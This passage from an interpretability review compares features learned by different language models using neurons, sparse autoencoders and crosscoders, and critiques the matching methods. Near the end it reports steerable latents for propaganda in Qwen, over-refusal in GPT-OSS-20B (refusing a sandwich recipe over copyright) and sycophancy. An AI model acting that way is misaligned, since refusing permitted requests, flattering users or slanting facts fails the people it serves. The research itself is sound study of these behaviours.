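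Some evidence suggests that copies do differ in this way. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy did worse on another than if it had always predicted the average activation. After a single rotation, fitted to one batch of activations, it worked almost as well as on the copy it was trained on. But McCann studied the residual stream, where the architecture gives individual entries no special role. In an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so it matters which directions the neurons occupy.

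Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, explain the difference with a network that has no nonlinear function, f(x) = W₂W₁x. If someone rotates the first layer by a matrix O, the second layer can cancel the rotation exactly:

W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x

They then rotated the layers of a real image classifier and retrained the layers above. The network still did about as badly as if the rotated layers had never been trained, so individual neurons matter to a network. But copies trained from different seeds didn't learn the same neurons, and except in the narrowest networks, two trained copies matched less well neuron by neuron than two untrained ones. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found stronger evidence for shared neurons, because image classifiers from different seeds aligned better neuron by neuron than after a random rotation. The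 two results are compatible if neurons match better than arbitrary directions but far from perfectly, which is roughly the situation in GPT-2.

Recent work gives more reason to use neurons as a unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 MLP neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour, and circuits of neurons were as small and as accurate as circuits of SAE latents.

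In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders from different seeds on one layer of a single language model. Transcoders are relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate what an MLP does to its input. With dictionaries of about 32,000 features, about 9,800 features appeared in both transcoders, and 7,600 of these closely followed individual neurons. With a million features, 22,000 appeared in both, and 10,500 of these closely followed neurons. Because the language model stayed the same, this shows that neurons are real parts of how one model works, but not that another model would have the same ones.

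If neurons are often good units, it is harder to blame the low figure entirely on the choice to compare neurons. But a unit that works well for describing one model can still be unsuitable for comparing two. If one network has six neurons for faces and another has five, as in Li's example, the sixth can be useful to its network without having a counterpart in the other. The 1,253 neurons are therefore better read as a minimum for what the copies share, at that threshold, than as an estimate of the total. Gurnee and colleagues proposed repeating the experiment with the latents of sparse autoencoders.

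## Dictionary features matched across Pythia, Gemma and Llama

Copies of GPT-2 could share many features and still have few matching neurons, so Lan and colleagues compared models by the latents of their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. They compared pairs of models that differ in more than the random seed: Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, and Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma and Llama are open model families from Google and Meta. The number before "m" or "B" in a name is roughly how many million or billion weights the model has.

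They proposed that the relations among latents are similar across models, which is a weaker claim than that different models learn the same features. For example, if the latents for "king" and "queen" point in similar directions in one model, the matching latents in another model should also point in directions similar to each other.

The researchers tested this with SVCCA and RSA, but each row of the tables they compared was a latent's direction in the model (its column of the decoder matrix W′) instead of an input. Inputs line up automatically because both models read the same text, but the researchers had to pair up the latents before comparing them.

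### Choosing the pairs

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and record how active every latent is at every token.
2. For each latent in one model, find the latent in the other whose activations correlate with it most.
3. Discard the pair if a space, a line break, a common punctuation mark or a special marker is among the five top tokens for either latent.
4. Discard the pair unless the two lists of top tokens have at least one word in common.
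5. Discard pairs with a correlation below 0.1, and pairs in which several latents chose the same partner.
6. Put the remaining directions into two tables, with partners in matching rows, and compute SVCCA and RSA.

Step 3 removes what the researchers call non-concept features. They suspected that these features produce bad matches, because a model can use a punctuation mark to store information about the words before it. One latent might be active on exclamation marks that follow a name, and another on exclamation marks that follow a mention of food. Their activations could correlate because both respond to "!", although they represent different things.

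These filters remove most of the latents. In the comparison of layer 3 of Pythia-70m with layer 5 of Pythia-160m, each model started with 32,768 latents. The token filters left 8,170 pairs, and removing many-to-one matches left 4,796, or 15% of the original number. About 20% of pairs survived in a typical comparison, and 7% in the Llama comparison.

This study used only 30,000 tokens for Pythia, 22,500 for Gemma and 10,000 for Llama, whereas Gurnee and colleagues had used 100 million to match neurons. A latent active on one token in a thousand would be active only 30 times in the Pythia sample and 10 times in the Llama sample. Two latents that are each active just once, on the same token, have a correlation of 1 whatever they represent. Using 90,000 tokens for Pythia gave similar results except at one layer, which supports the overall scores more than it supports individual pairs.

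Step 1 also requires both models to use the same tokenizer, so the study compared only related models, never Pythia with Gemma or Gemma with Llama. The two Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, and Google trained both Gemma 2 models to imitate the predictions of a larger model. Agreement within each pair therefore does little to rule out shared text or copying as the explanation.

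### High SVCCA, low RSA

Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70. When the researchers paired features at random, the score averaged 0.009. The RSA score was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. They singled out this comparison from a grid of layer pairs in which the middle layers scored highest, so 0.70 is near the top of the range. The Llama comparison, at layer 25, scored 0.3.

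RSA may be low partly because unrelated decoder directions are typically almost the same distance apart, so small differences between models can greatly change the rank order of distances that RSA uses. SAE training usually gives every decoder direction a length of 1, and two such directions with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2-2B's vectors, unrelated directions typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero, which puts them between 1.40 and 1.43 apart.

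A comparison within the same study supports this reading. Gemma-1-2B and its Instruct version, which Google trained further to follow instructions, had an SVCCA of 0.84 but an RSA of only 0.25. Since two versions of one model reach only 0.25, an RSA of 0.195 between two different models is better than it looks.

The researchers also tested groups of latents with related meanings. They asked GPT-4 for lists of words about topics such as emotions or nature, edited the lists by hand, and selected latents with those words among their top tokens. They then compared each group's score with its average score after shuffling which latents were paired within the group.

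| Group | Pythia: pairs | SVCCA | Shuffled | Gemma 1 and 2: pairs | SVCCA | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

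All the groups passed except countries in Gemma, where 7% of random shuffles did at least as well as the real pairing (p = 0.07). This exception is notable because place neurons were the strongest candidates for natural concepts in GPT-2, but it is only weak evidence that Gemma models represent countries differently. The group had only 21 pairs, and shuffled scores are higher in small groups because SVCCA can find matching directions more easily when there are few rows.

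It is also unclear how well the groups correspond to concepts. In the emotions group, "free" was a top token for 4 of the 24 latents in one Pythia model and 5 in the other, though most uses of "free" on the web have nothing to do with emotion. The names of the months had the highest RSA score in Pythia, at 0.76, compared with 0.10 for countries. This very strong agreement, like that for GPT-2's letter neurons, involves a human convention.

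### What random pairing leaves untested

The random-pairing baseline shows that the pairing of latents matters. But the researchers shuffled only pairs that had already passed the filters, without repeating the search for the best match or the filtering. Some of the difference between 0.70 and 0.009 may therefore come from those steps.

Filtering can change the score. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs from different seeds on a one-layer model of children's stories, and SVCCA rose from 0.73 to 0.94 when they removed latents for full stops and padding. Removing latents for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73, so the gain depended on which pairs were dropped rather than how many. In one comparison of Pythia layers, removing many-to-one matches raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35. These filters may all be justified, but a score of 0.70 applies to the latents that passed and gives little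 information about the other four-fifths.

A stricter null test would repeat the whole procedure on data that can't contain real matches. One could, for example, line up the first model's activations on each passage with the second model's activations on a different passage, then find best matches, apply every filter and compute the scores. Repeating this several hundred times would show what the pipeline produces from unrelated activations. Few feature pairs might survive the filters, so the real score should be computed on equally small samples to make the two comparable. Some retests of the Platonic hypothesis similarly use permutations to calibrate other scores.

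This null would also show how much the shared-word filter contributes. Even with mismatched passages, any pairs that passed the filter would share a top word, and both models may place latents for "rain" near latents for "snow". If these accidental pairs scored 0.4, the filter alone could explain more than half of the 0.70.

Coarse similarities between models can also produce a higher score than random pairing. Suppose half the surviving latents respond to single words and half to topics, and each model puts the words at +1 and the topics at −1 along some direction. The positions of partners along that direction then have a correlation of 1, even if the models agree about nothing else. Shuffling all the partners brings the correlation down to about 0, but shuffling words only with words and topics only with topics leaves it at 1. SVCCA averages over many directions, so one such split couldn't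 produce 0.70, though several might contribute to it. Shuffling partners within groups that have similar frequencies and top words would test whether coarse similarities explain the score.

Matching activations don't guarantee a high similarity score, which is a good reply to the worry about selection. The pipeline pairs latents by when they are active, while SVCCA and RSA compare the directions in which they point. Two latents could respond to exactly the same words and still relate quite differently to the other latents in their models. Lan and colleagues report that a set of pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 can have an SVCCA of only 0.03. The first layer of every model also failed the test, although it went through the same procedure.

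This reply probably doesn't remove the worry completely. Within one model, an SAE usually detects a feature along roughly the direction it uses to rebuild it, so a latent's direction and its activations are related. In each model, latents that respond to similar text may therefore point in similar directions, and choosing pairs by their activations would then favour pairs with similar relations. The 0.03 may also be a special case, since the comparison that rose to 0.35 after filtering also started at 0.03.

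In a control reported in the appendix, the researchers randomized the weights of Pythia-70m, except in the layer that turns tokens into vectors, and trained SAEs on the result. Comparing these with SAEs from the trained model gave very low scores, and only 1% of pairs survived. This shows that SAEs don't find the same arrangement in every network that processes English. The 1% isn't directly comparable with the usual 20%, though, because SAEs that the researchers trained themselves, on 100 million tokens instead of about 8 billion, kept only 2–4% of pairs even when both language models had trained weights.

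The control also compares a random network with a trained one. Measuring how much agreement the architecture and the text can produce without learning would require comparing two networks with different random weights.

### Transformers and Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) tested a larger difference in architecture by comparing Mamba with transformers, the design behind GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma and Llama. A transformer can access earlier tokens directly, whereas Mamba keeps a running summary that it updates at each token. Using SAEs, they found that most features were similar in the two models.

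They also looked at induction circuits, which continue a pattern that has appeared before. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter", an induction circuit predicts "Potter" after the next "Harry". Mamba's circuits had a structure analogous to those in transformers, except that Mamba writes information about a token into its running summary at the following position. The researchers call this difference "Off-by-One".

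This comparison across architectures is stronger evidence than a comparison of two Gemma models, because attention is a poor explanation for the agreement. Shared training text could still explain it, as could a tendency of SAEs to produce similar latents. The claim that most features match also depends on how similar two features must be to count as a match.

### Two dictionaries for the same model

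Two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different latents, so a latent missing from another model's dictionary may still correspond to a feature in that model.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how many latents two SAEs share when they are trained on the same activations in the same order and differ only in random seed. They paired the latents one to one, using an algorithm that maximized the average cosine similarity between partners. They did this separately for the encoder directions, which detect a feature, and the decoder directions, which reconstruct it. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

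SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on one feedforward (MLP) layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Many unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. This description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automatic test of how well it predicts the latent's activity. The latent's assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher who found the citation latent in one model but not in another might conclude that only one of them had the concept, but the same difference can arise between two SAEs of a single model.

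The Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same random seed. The comparison of Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B used SAEs from this collection. The two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions, so the SAEs can't have had identical starting weights, and the shared seed may not have affected the comparison. Training new SAEs from different seeds would show whether it did.

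### What the unstable latents are

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match, meaning a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but about 52% of latents had one in at least 95% of them, and about 10% had one in 5% or fewer.

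Removing the stable latents did far more damage than removing the unstable ones, both to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when it had to use that reconstruction. This was true even though the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to compensate for unstable latents being active less often.

Automatic descriptions of unstable latents, those that change from one SAE to the next, mentioned substrings 39% of the time and phrases 4% of the time. For stable latents, the figures were 11% and 32%. Unstable latents therefore often respond to fragments of spelling, so leaving them out of a comparison between models would lose relatively few plausible concepts.

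The unstable latents rarely reappear individually, but together they occupy a region of the model's space that is similar in every SAE, so they are not simply noise. If a model arranges the months in a circle, for example, one SAE might cover the circle with latents centred on January, April, July and October, and another with latents centred on February, May, August and November. Few individual latents would match, although both SAEs describe the same circle.

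The researchers tested this explanation on synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, and SAEs from different seeds recovered them almost perfectly. The other twenty lay in a single plane, and their latents reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a small space is therefore enough to make their latents unstable, but it may not explain every unstable latent in GPT-2.

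When the experiment was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but the automatic descriptions could still score well. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a model learned a feature, so it helps to also check whether the feature reappears across SAEs.

### Why large dictionaries agree less

Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a model's space and not a list of its true features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of true features, which they call atoms. They assume that a model's vector for a text x is a sum

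f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where aᵢ is the direction of atom i and zᵢ(x) is its strength in that text, which is zero for all but a few atoms. They proved that if the atoms occur in enough different combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes every text exactly must use at least twice as many entries for some texts.

They also proved that a dictionary with too few entries for all the atoms will still learn the most common ones. Someone who saw a tree beside a pavement every day could invent one word for the combination, but would then struggle to describe a tree in a field. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more economical in the long run. In the theorem, a dictionary of size m recovers atom i if

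pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of texts that contain the atom, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms less common than the m most common, and C is a constant. The theorem makes no promise about rarer atoms, so SAEs with different seeds could agree on the common ones and differ on the rest.

To test the theory, they trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. For Google's gemini-embedding-2, they also trained SAEs of three sizes from a second seed. Larger SAEs had more latents with a match in the other SAE, but these made up a smaller share of the total. With 512 latents, 470 (91.8%) had a match, compared with 3,564 (87.0%) of 4,096 and 17,856 (54.5%) of 32,768.

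This pattern fits the theory, since larger dictionaries include more rare features, but it would also fit the view that there are no true features and that finer divisions are more arbitrary. Comparing SAEs of different sizes supports the theory more strongly. About 73% of the directions in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 latents. Many coarse features therefore remain when an SAE has enough latents to represent finer ones.

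An SAE's type and training affect its stability across seeds, as does its size. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that an older design, which penalises total activation instead of allowing a fixed number of active latents, had almost no unstable latents but rebuilt the model's vectors less accurately. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on large weights to SAEs for Pythia-70M. The proportion of working latents shared across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But most latents stopped working, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one SAE, so the number of shared latents would have grown much less than the proportion did, from fewer than 330 to about 600.

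| Model | Latents per SAE | Agreement between seeds | Similarity required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% | encoder and decoder |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% | encoder and decoder |
| Pythia-70M, no weight penalty | 16,384 | under 2% | encoder and decoder |
| Pythia-70M, weight penalty | 16,384, of which about 1,700 working | about 35% of working latents | encoder and decoder |
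| GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% on average | decoder |
| gemini-embedding-2 | 512 | 91.8% | decoder |
| gemini-embedding-2 | 4,096 | 87.0% | decoder |
| gemini-embedding-2 | 32,768 | 54.5% | decoder |

### Reading comparisons between models against this ceiling

Agreement between two SAEs for the same model sets a rough ceiling for comparisons between models. Suppose that two models had exactly the same features, and that a latent in one SAE had a 30% chance of appearing in another SAE for the same model. Comparing the two models would then match only about 30% of latents, even though they had everything in common. If the models share only some of their features, the expected result is roughly

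matches between models = share of features in common × ceiling

A match rate of 20% is almost impossible to interpret without knowing the ceiling. It would suggest that the models share about two-thirds of their features if the ceiling is 30%, but only about a fifth if it is 92%.

The formula assumes that SAEs recover shared features as reliably as features found in only one model. This is probably wrong, because common features are more stable and presumably more likely to occur in both models. Dividing by the average ceiling would then overstate how much the models share. A low ceiling makes a low match rate less informative, but it isn't evidence of hidden agreement.

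The ceiling, which is the score for two SAEs trained on the same model, has to come from the same kind of SAE and the same matching rule as the comparison between models. The 20% of pairs that survived in the study of Pythia, Gemma and Llama can't be divided by the 30% for Llama 3 8B, because the first study required a correlation of at least 0.1 and a shared word, while the second required a cosine similarity of 0.7. SVCCA scores have the same problem. When Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs from different seeds on Pythia-70m, matching layers averaged only 0.376, well below the 0.70 between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The Pythia score was lower because its SAEs had learned from much less text. A ceiling for the Gemma result would require a second SAE for each of the two Gemma models.

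Peng and colleagues also compared Gemini's embedding model with Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using SAEs with 131,072 latents each. About 11,000 latents (8% of each dictionary) matched with an activation correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) with at least 0.5. The shared latents included ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs, comments in computer code and milkvetch, a group of flowering plants. Agreement between seeds had already fallen to 54.5% at a quarter of this dictionary size and may be much lower here, so the 8% may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks. Testing this would require measuring agreement between seeds by activation correlation too, because the 54.5% compares directions.

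Researchers could improve such comparisons by training several SAEs on each model, keeping only the latents that reappear across seeds, and then matching those between models. Latents that don't reappear would need to be compared by the regions they span instead of matched individually. Training one dictionary jointly on both models avoids the matching step but raises other problems.

Researchers should also check that matched latents have the same effect on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which compares SAEs for the vision model DINOv2, recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of this effect, alongside how many have a high decoder cosine. The share of pairs that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11, so a ceiling measured at one layer may not apply at another, even with the same SAE recipe.

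## Dictionaries trained jointly on two models

A crosscoder learns one set of latents for both models, so there is no need to match the latents of separately trained SAEs. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, partly to find what changes inside a model during further training.

### One latent with two directions

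Let x_A and x_B be the two models' activations on the same piece of text. Leaving out some constants, the crosscoder computes

h = σ(W_A x_A + W_B x_B)

x̂_A = W′_A h, x̂_B = W′_B h

Each model has its own encoder W and decoder W′, but the list of latent activations h is common to both. Training minimises a single loss:

loss = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σᵢ hᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the directions of latent i in the two models. The last term, an L1 penalty with strength λ, keeps most latents at zero on any given input.

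Because h is common to both models, a latent is always active on the same text in both. With separately trained SAEs, matching activations are a finding, but in a crosscoder they are part of the design. Only the two directions can differ, so researchers label latents by the relative decoder norm, which compares the directions' lengths:

R = ‖a‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖b‖)

A value near 0.5 means the two models share the feature, and a value near 0 or 1 means it is exclusive to one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a variant, ½(1 + (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)/max(‖a‖, ‖b‖)). They count values from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared and values below 0.1 or above 0.9 as exclusive.

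| Length in A | Length in B | R | Minder's variant | Label under Minder's cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | shared |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | neither |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.95 | exclusive to A |

Neither formula takes account of where the directions point.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. The latents formed three clear groups, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. This overlap is unsurprising, since one model was trained from the other. A shared latent's directions in the two models were usually closely aligned, but for a few thousand latents their correlation was very low or negative. The researchers suspected that Claude 3 Sonnet uses these concepts in a new way, but they didn't investigate.

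### Why shared latents have an advantage

Suppose representing a feature lowers the reconstruction error by 5 in each model and adds a penalty of 2 in each. One shared latent then improves the loss by 10 − 4 = 6. Two exclusive latents, one per model, improve it by 3 each, also 6 in total. The shared latent therefore incurs the same total penalty but takes up one dictionary entry instead of two.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues argue in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this saving matters because real models have far more features than any dictionary can hold. A feature found in only one model is worth half as much as a shared one, but it can still get an entry if it is active more often or merges with other features. In comparisons of small Claude models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated things.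 They reproduced the difference in frequency on synthetic data with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but it disappeared with 450 features and 4,096 latents.

This preference can also make two different features look like one. Suppose model A has a feature for medicine and model B has only a feature for formal academic prose. If most of the academic prose in the training data is medical, a single latent that is active on medical abstracts will help to reconstruct both models. Its two directions may be equally long, so it would be labeled "shared", even though a geology abstract would activate model B's feature and not model A's.

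A jointly trained dictionary can introduce a behavior that a model lacked. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) trained 48 crosscoders on a small Qwen model and a version that had learned to call software tools. The original model never named the right tool in their test. When they replaced its activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, it named the right tool on 6.8% of prompts on average, though never in the required format. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that everything in it was already in the model.

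### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. These models have different tokenizers, so one may encode "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". To align them, the researchers extended the shorter stretch of tokens until both covered the same text, then paired the activations at the last token of each. This worked for over 99% of passages.

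An ordinary crosscoder for Llama and Qwen showed a clear preference for shared latents. Even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average R of only 0.89, and the 500 most specific to Qwen averaged 0.17. No latent in either group was exclusive to one model.

Their remedy, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, divides the dictionary before training. In the main experiments, 5% of the 131,072 latents could read from and write to only the first model, another 5% only the second, and the remaining 90% both. On synthetic data with known answers, this design recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false alarms. The researchers accept the false alarms because they want to find unexpected and possibly dangerous behaviour. The design is less suited to counting shared concepts, because the researchers choose the number of exclusive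 latents in advance.

They therefore also tested exclusivity without the crosscoder. They trained a linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate a latent's direction from one model to the other, and added the direction to each model's activations as it generated text. Another language model judged how similar the effects on the two models were. The reserved latents got the top score for exclusivity more often than the most one-sided latents of an ordinary crosscoder.

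The exclusive latents they confirmed in this way mostly concern how a model behaves:

- In Qwen, one latent controls agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer.
- In Llama, one controls claims of American superiority.
- In GPT-OSS-20B, one controls refusals over copyright. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

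The DeepSeek model also had a Communist Party latent, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so this is hardly an independent replication. The five Llama–Qwen runs varied the seed or the share of reserved latents. The party latent appeared in all five and the American one in four. Most of the reserved latents didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers also searched the latents' descriptions for potentially harmful content, so these examples may not be typical.

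They caution that finding a latent exclusive to one model does not show that the other model lacks the concept, only that it represents the concept differently. Llama, for example, can represent the Communist Party's positions without having a single direction that makes it adopt them.

### Latents that only look exclusive

Crosscoders can also produce the opposite error. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and identified two reasons the L1 penalty makes many latents look exclusive to the chat model when the base model has them too.

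They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 and should contribute a vector of length 2 to the chat model and 0.5 to the base model, and that λ is 1. Training minimises (2 − u)² + u for the chat model, which gives a length u of 1.5, and (0.5 − u)² + u for the base model, which gives a length of 0. Minder's variant is 0.875 with the true lengths, just outside the exclusive range, but 1 with the trained lengths, which is inside it.

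The other cause is latent decoupling, in which the base model's version of a feature ends up in different latents. If a feature has length 2 in both models, the penalty for one shared latent is 2 + 2. The penalty is the same for a chat-only latent and a base-only latent together if they are active on the same text, so it does nothing to prevent the split. Limited dictionary space should discourage such duplicates, but Minder and colleagues found pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent with a cosine similarity of 1.

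Their test, latent scaling, asks how much of a supposedly chat-only latent would help to explain the base model. It finds the multiplier β that minimises

Σₓ ‖β h(x) d − x_base‖²

where d is the latent's direction in the chat model and the sum runs over the texts x. Dividing this β by the one for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 for a truly exclusive latent and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. To tell the causes apart, the researchers repeated the calculation on two parts of the base model's activations. A high ratio in the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct points to shrinkage, and a high ratio in the part it did reconstruct points to decoupling.

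Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed this test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of text, about 100 per token here. This method no longer pulls short directions to zero, and it discourages duplicated features because each one takes up two of the 100 places. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only latents passed the test.

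They also tested whether latents with this label account for the difference between the two models' predictions. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, added some of them to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Near the start of a reply, the half with the highest norms closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the highest norms did no better than the other half. Later work, including *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), has adopted the remedy.

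BatchTopK doesn't make the label "shared" any more reliable, though. One shared latent takes up one of the 100 places, while two exclusive latents take up two, which should strengthen the bias toward sharing. Minder and colleagues focused on chat-only latents and left the shared ones "relatively unexplored".

### Opposite directions in separately trained models

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares two models that did not share a base model. One was a mixture of experts (MoE), which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, and the other was a dense model. Both had five layers and were trained on the same set of about a billion tokens from scientific papers, code and children's stories.

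An ordinary crosscoder labelled many latents as shared although their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers concluded that it overestimates what such different models share. They then used BatchTopK and, following Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, designated some latents as shared in advance, which forces both directions of each of these latents to be identical. This produced 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the MoE. These labels are loose because the cut-offs were 0.3 and 0.7 on Minder's variant, so a latent can count as exclusive to the dense model even if its direction in the MoE is more than half as long as its direction in the dense model.

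The designated latents necessarily had a cosine similarity of about 1. The other shared latents had lower similarities, some close to −1.

Separately trained models have no common axes, so a cosine of −1 doesn't show that they use a concept in opposite ways. Someone could flip the sign of every number in model B's vectors and adjust the weights that write and read them. The model would make exactly the same predictions, but every cosine of 1 with model A would become −1. A suitable rotation could turn it into 0 instead. Low cosines are therefore expected even if the models share every feature, and they can't establish that the crosscoder overestimated the agreement. A chat model inherits its axes from its base model, so the angle between their vectors is informative. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares such pairs, and sensibly measures the angle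 as well as the relative norm.

Values close to −1 are still odd, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. The designated latents may be responsible. Suppose a feature should point along (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other. A designated latent has to write the same vector into both, and the best compromise is (0.5, 0.5). This leaves corrections of (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which are equally long and exactly opposite. A second latent that supplied them would count as shared, with a cosine of −1 between its two directions.

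### Testing a "shared" label

The most direct check is to compute the latents from one model at a time. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *SharedSAE*, using a single dictionary for four models of one to two billion weights from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. During training, they selected the active latents jointly from all four models half of the time and used one model's activations alone for the rest. They compared this design with two earlier ones, SPARC, which always selects jointly, and *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which encodes each batch from one model and reconstructs the activations of all the models. The figures below are the median correlation between a latent's activations in different models.

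| Dictionary | Models select latents jointly | Each model selects alone |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| Universal SAE | not applicable | 0.000 |
| SharedSAE | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | not applicable | 0.428 |

SPARC had the best score under joint selection, so a high score there is weak evidence about the models. Its drop to zero overstates the problem, because rarely active latents dominate the median. On a core of about 7,600 latents, SPARC's correlations were still around 0.75.

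Training also produced part of SharedSAE's agreement, because its loss rewards latents from one model that can reconstruct the others' activations. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing that reward lowered the correlation from 0.874 to 0.698. A better test is to train the dictionary without one model, freeze it, and train only an encoder and decoder for that model. Models added this way matched the original correlation of 0.785, and the dictionary reconstructed their activations 98% as well as their own SAEs did. This shows that the information is available in all four models, though an encoder might extract a pattern that its model never uses as a unit.

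Lan and colleagues used RSA to compare the relations among latents within each model, which avoids the problem of arbitrary axes. On the latents that all four models use, SharedSAE had an RSA score of 0.31, against 0.00 for shuffled pairs. SVCCA, which also ignores rotations, gave 0.34, against 0.17 for shuffled pairs. Ognev and colleagues consider these results weaker evidence than the overlap in the latents the models select.

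Latents labeled as exclusive to one model also need to be checked on more data. On 20,000 tokens, 1,397 of SharedSAE's latents seemed to belong to only one model. On 100,000 tokens, 305 of these still did, 497 turned out to be shared, and the rest were too rare to classify.

A shared latent should also play a similar role in each model. Ognev and colleagues scored latents on how they relate to the model's input and how they affect its output, and these scores correlated across models at only 0.52 and 0.48. Jiralerspong and Bricken had an encouraging result for one behaviour. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the ten shared latents closest to it, and combined the same latents' directions in Qwen. Adding this combined direction made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way.

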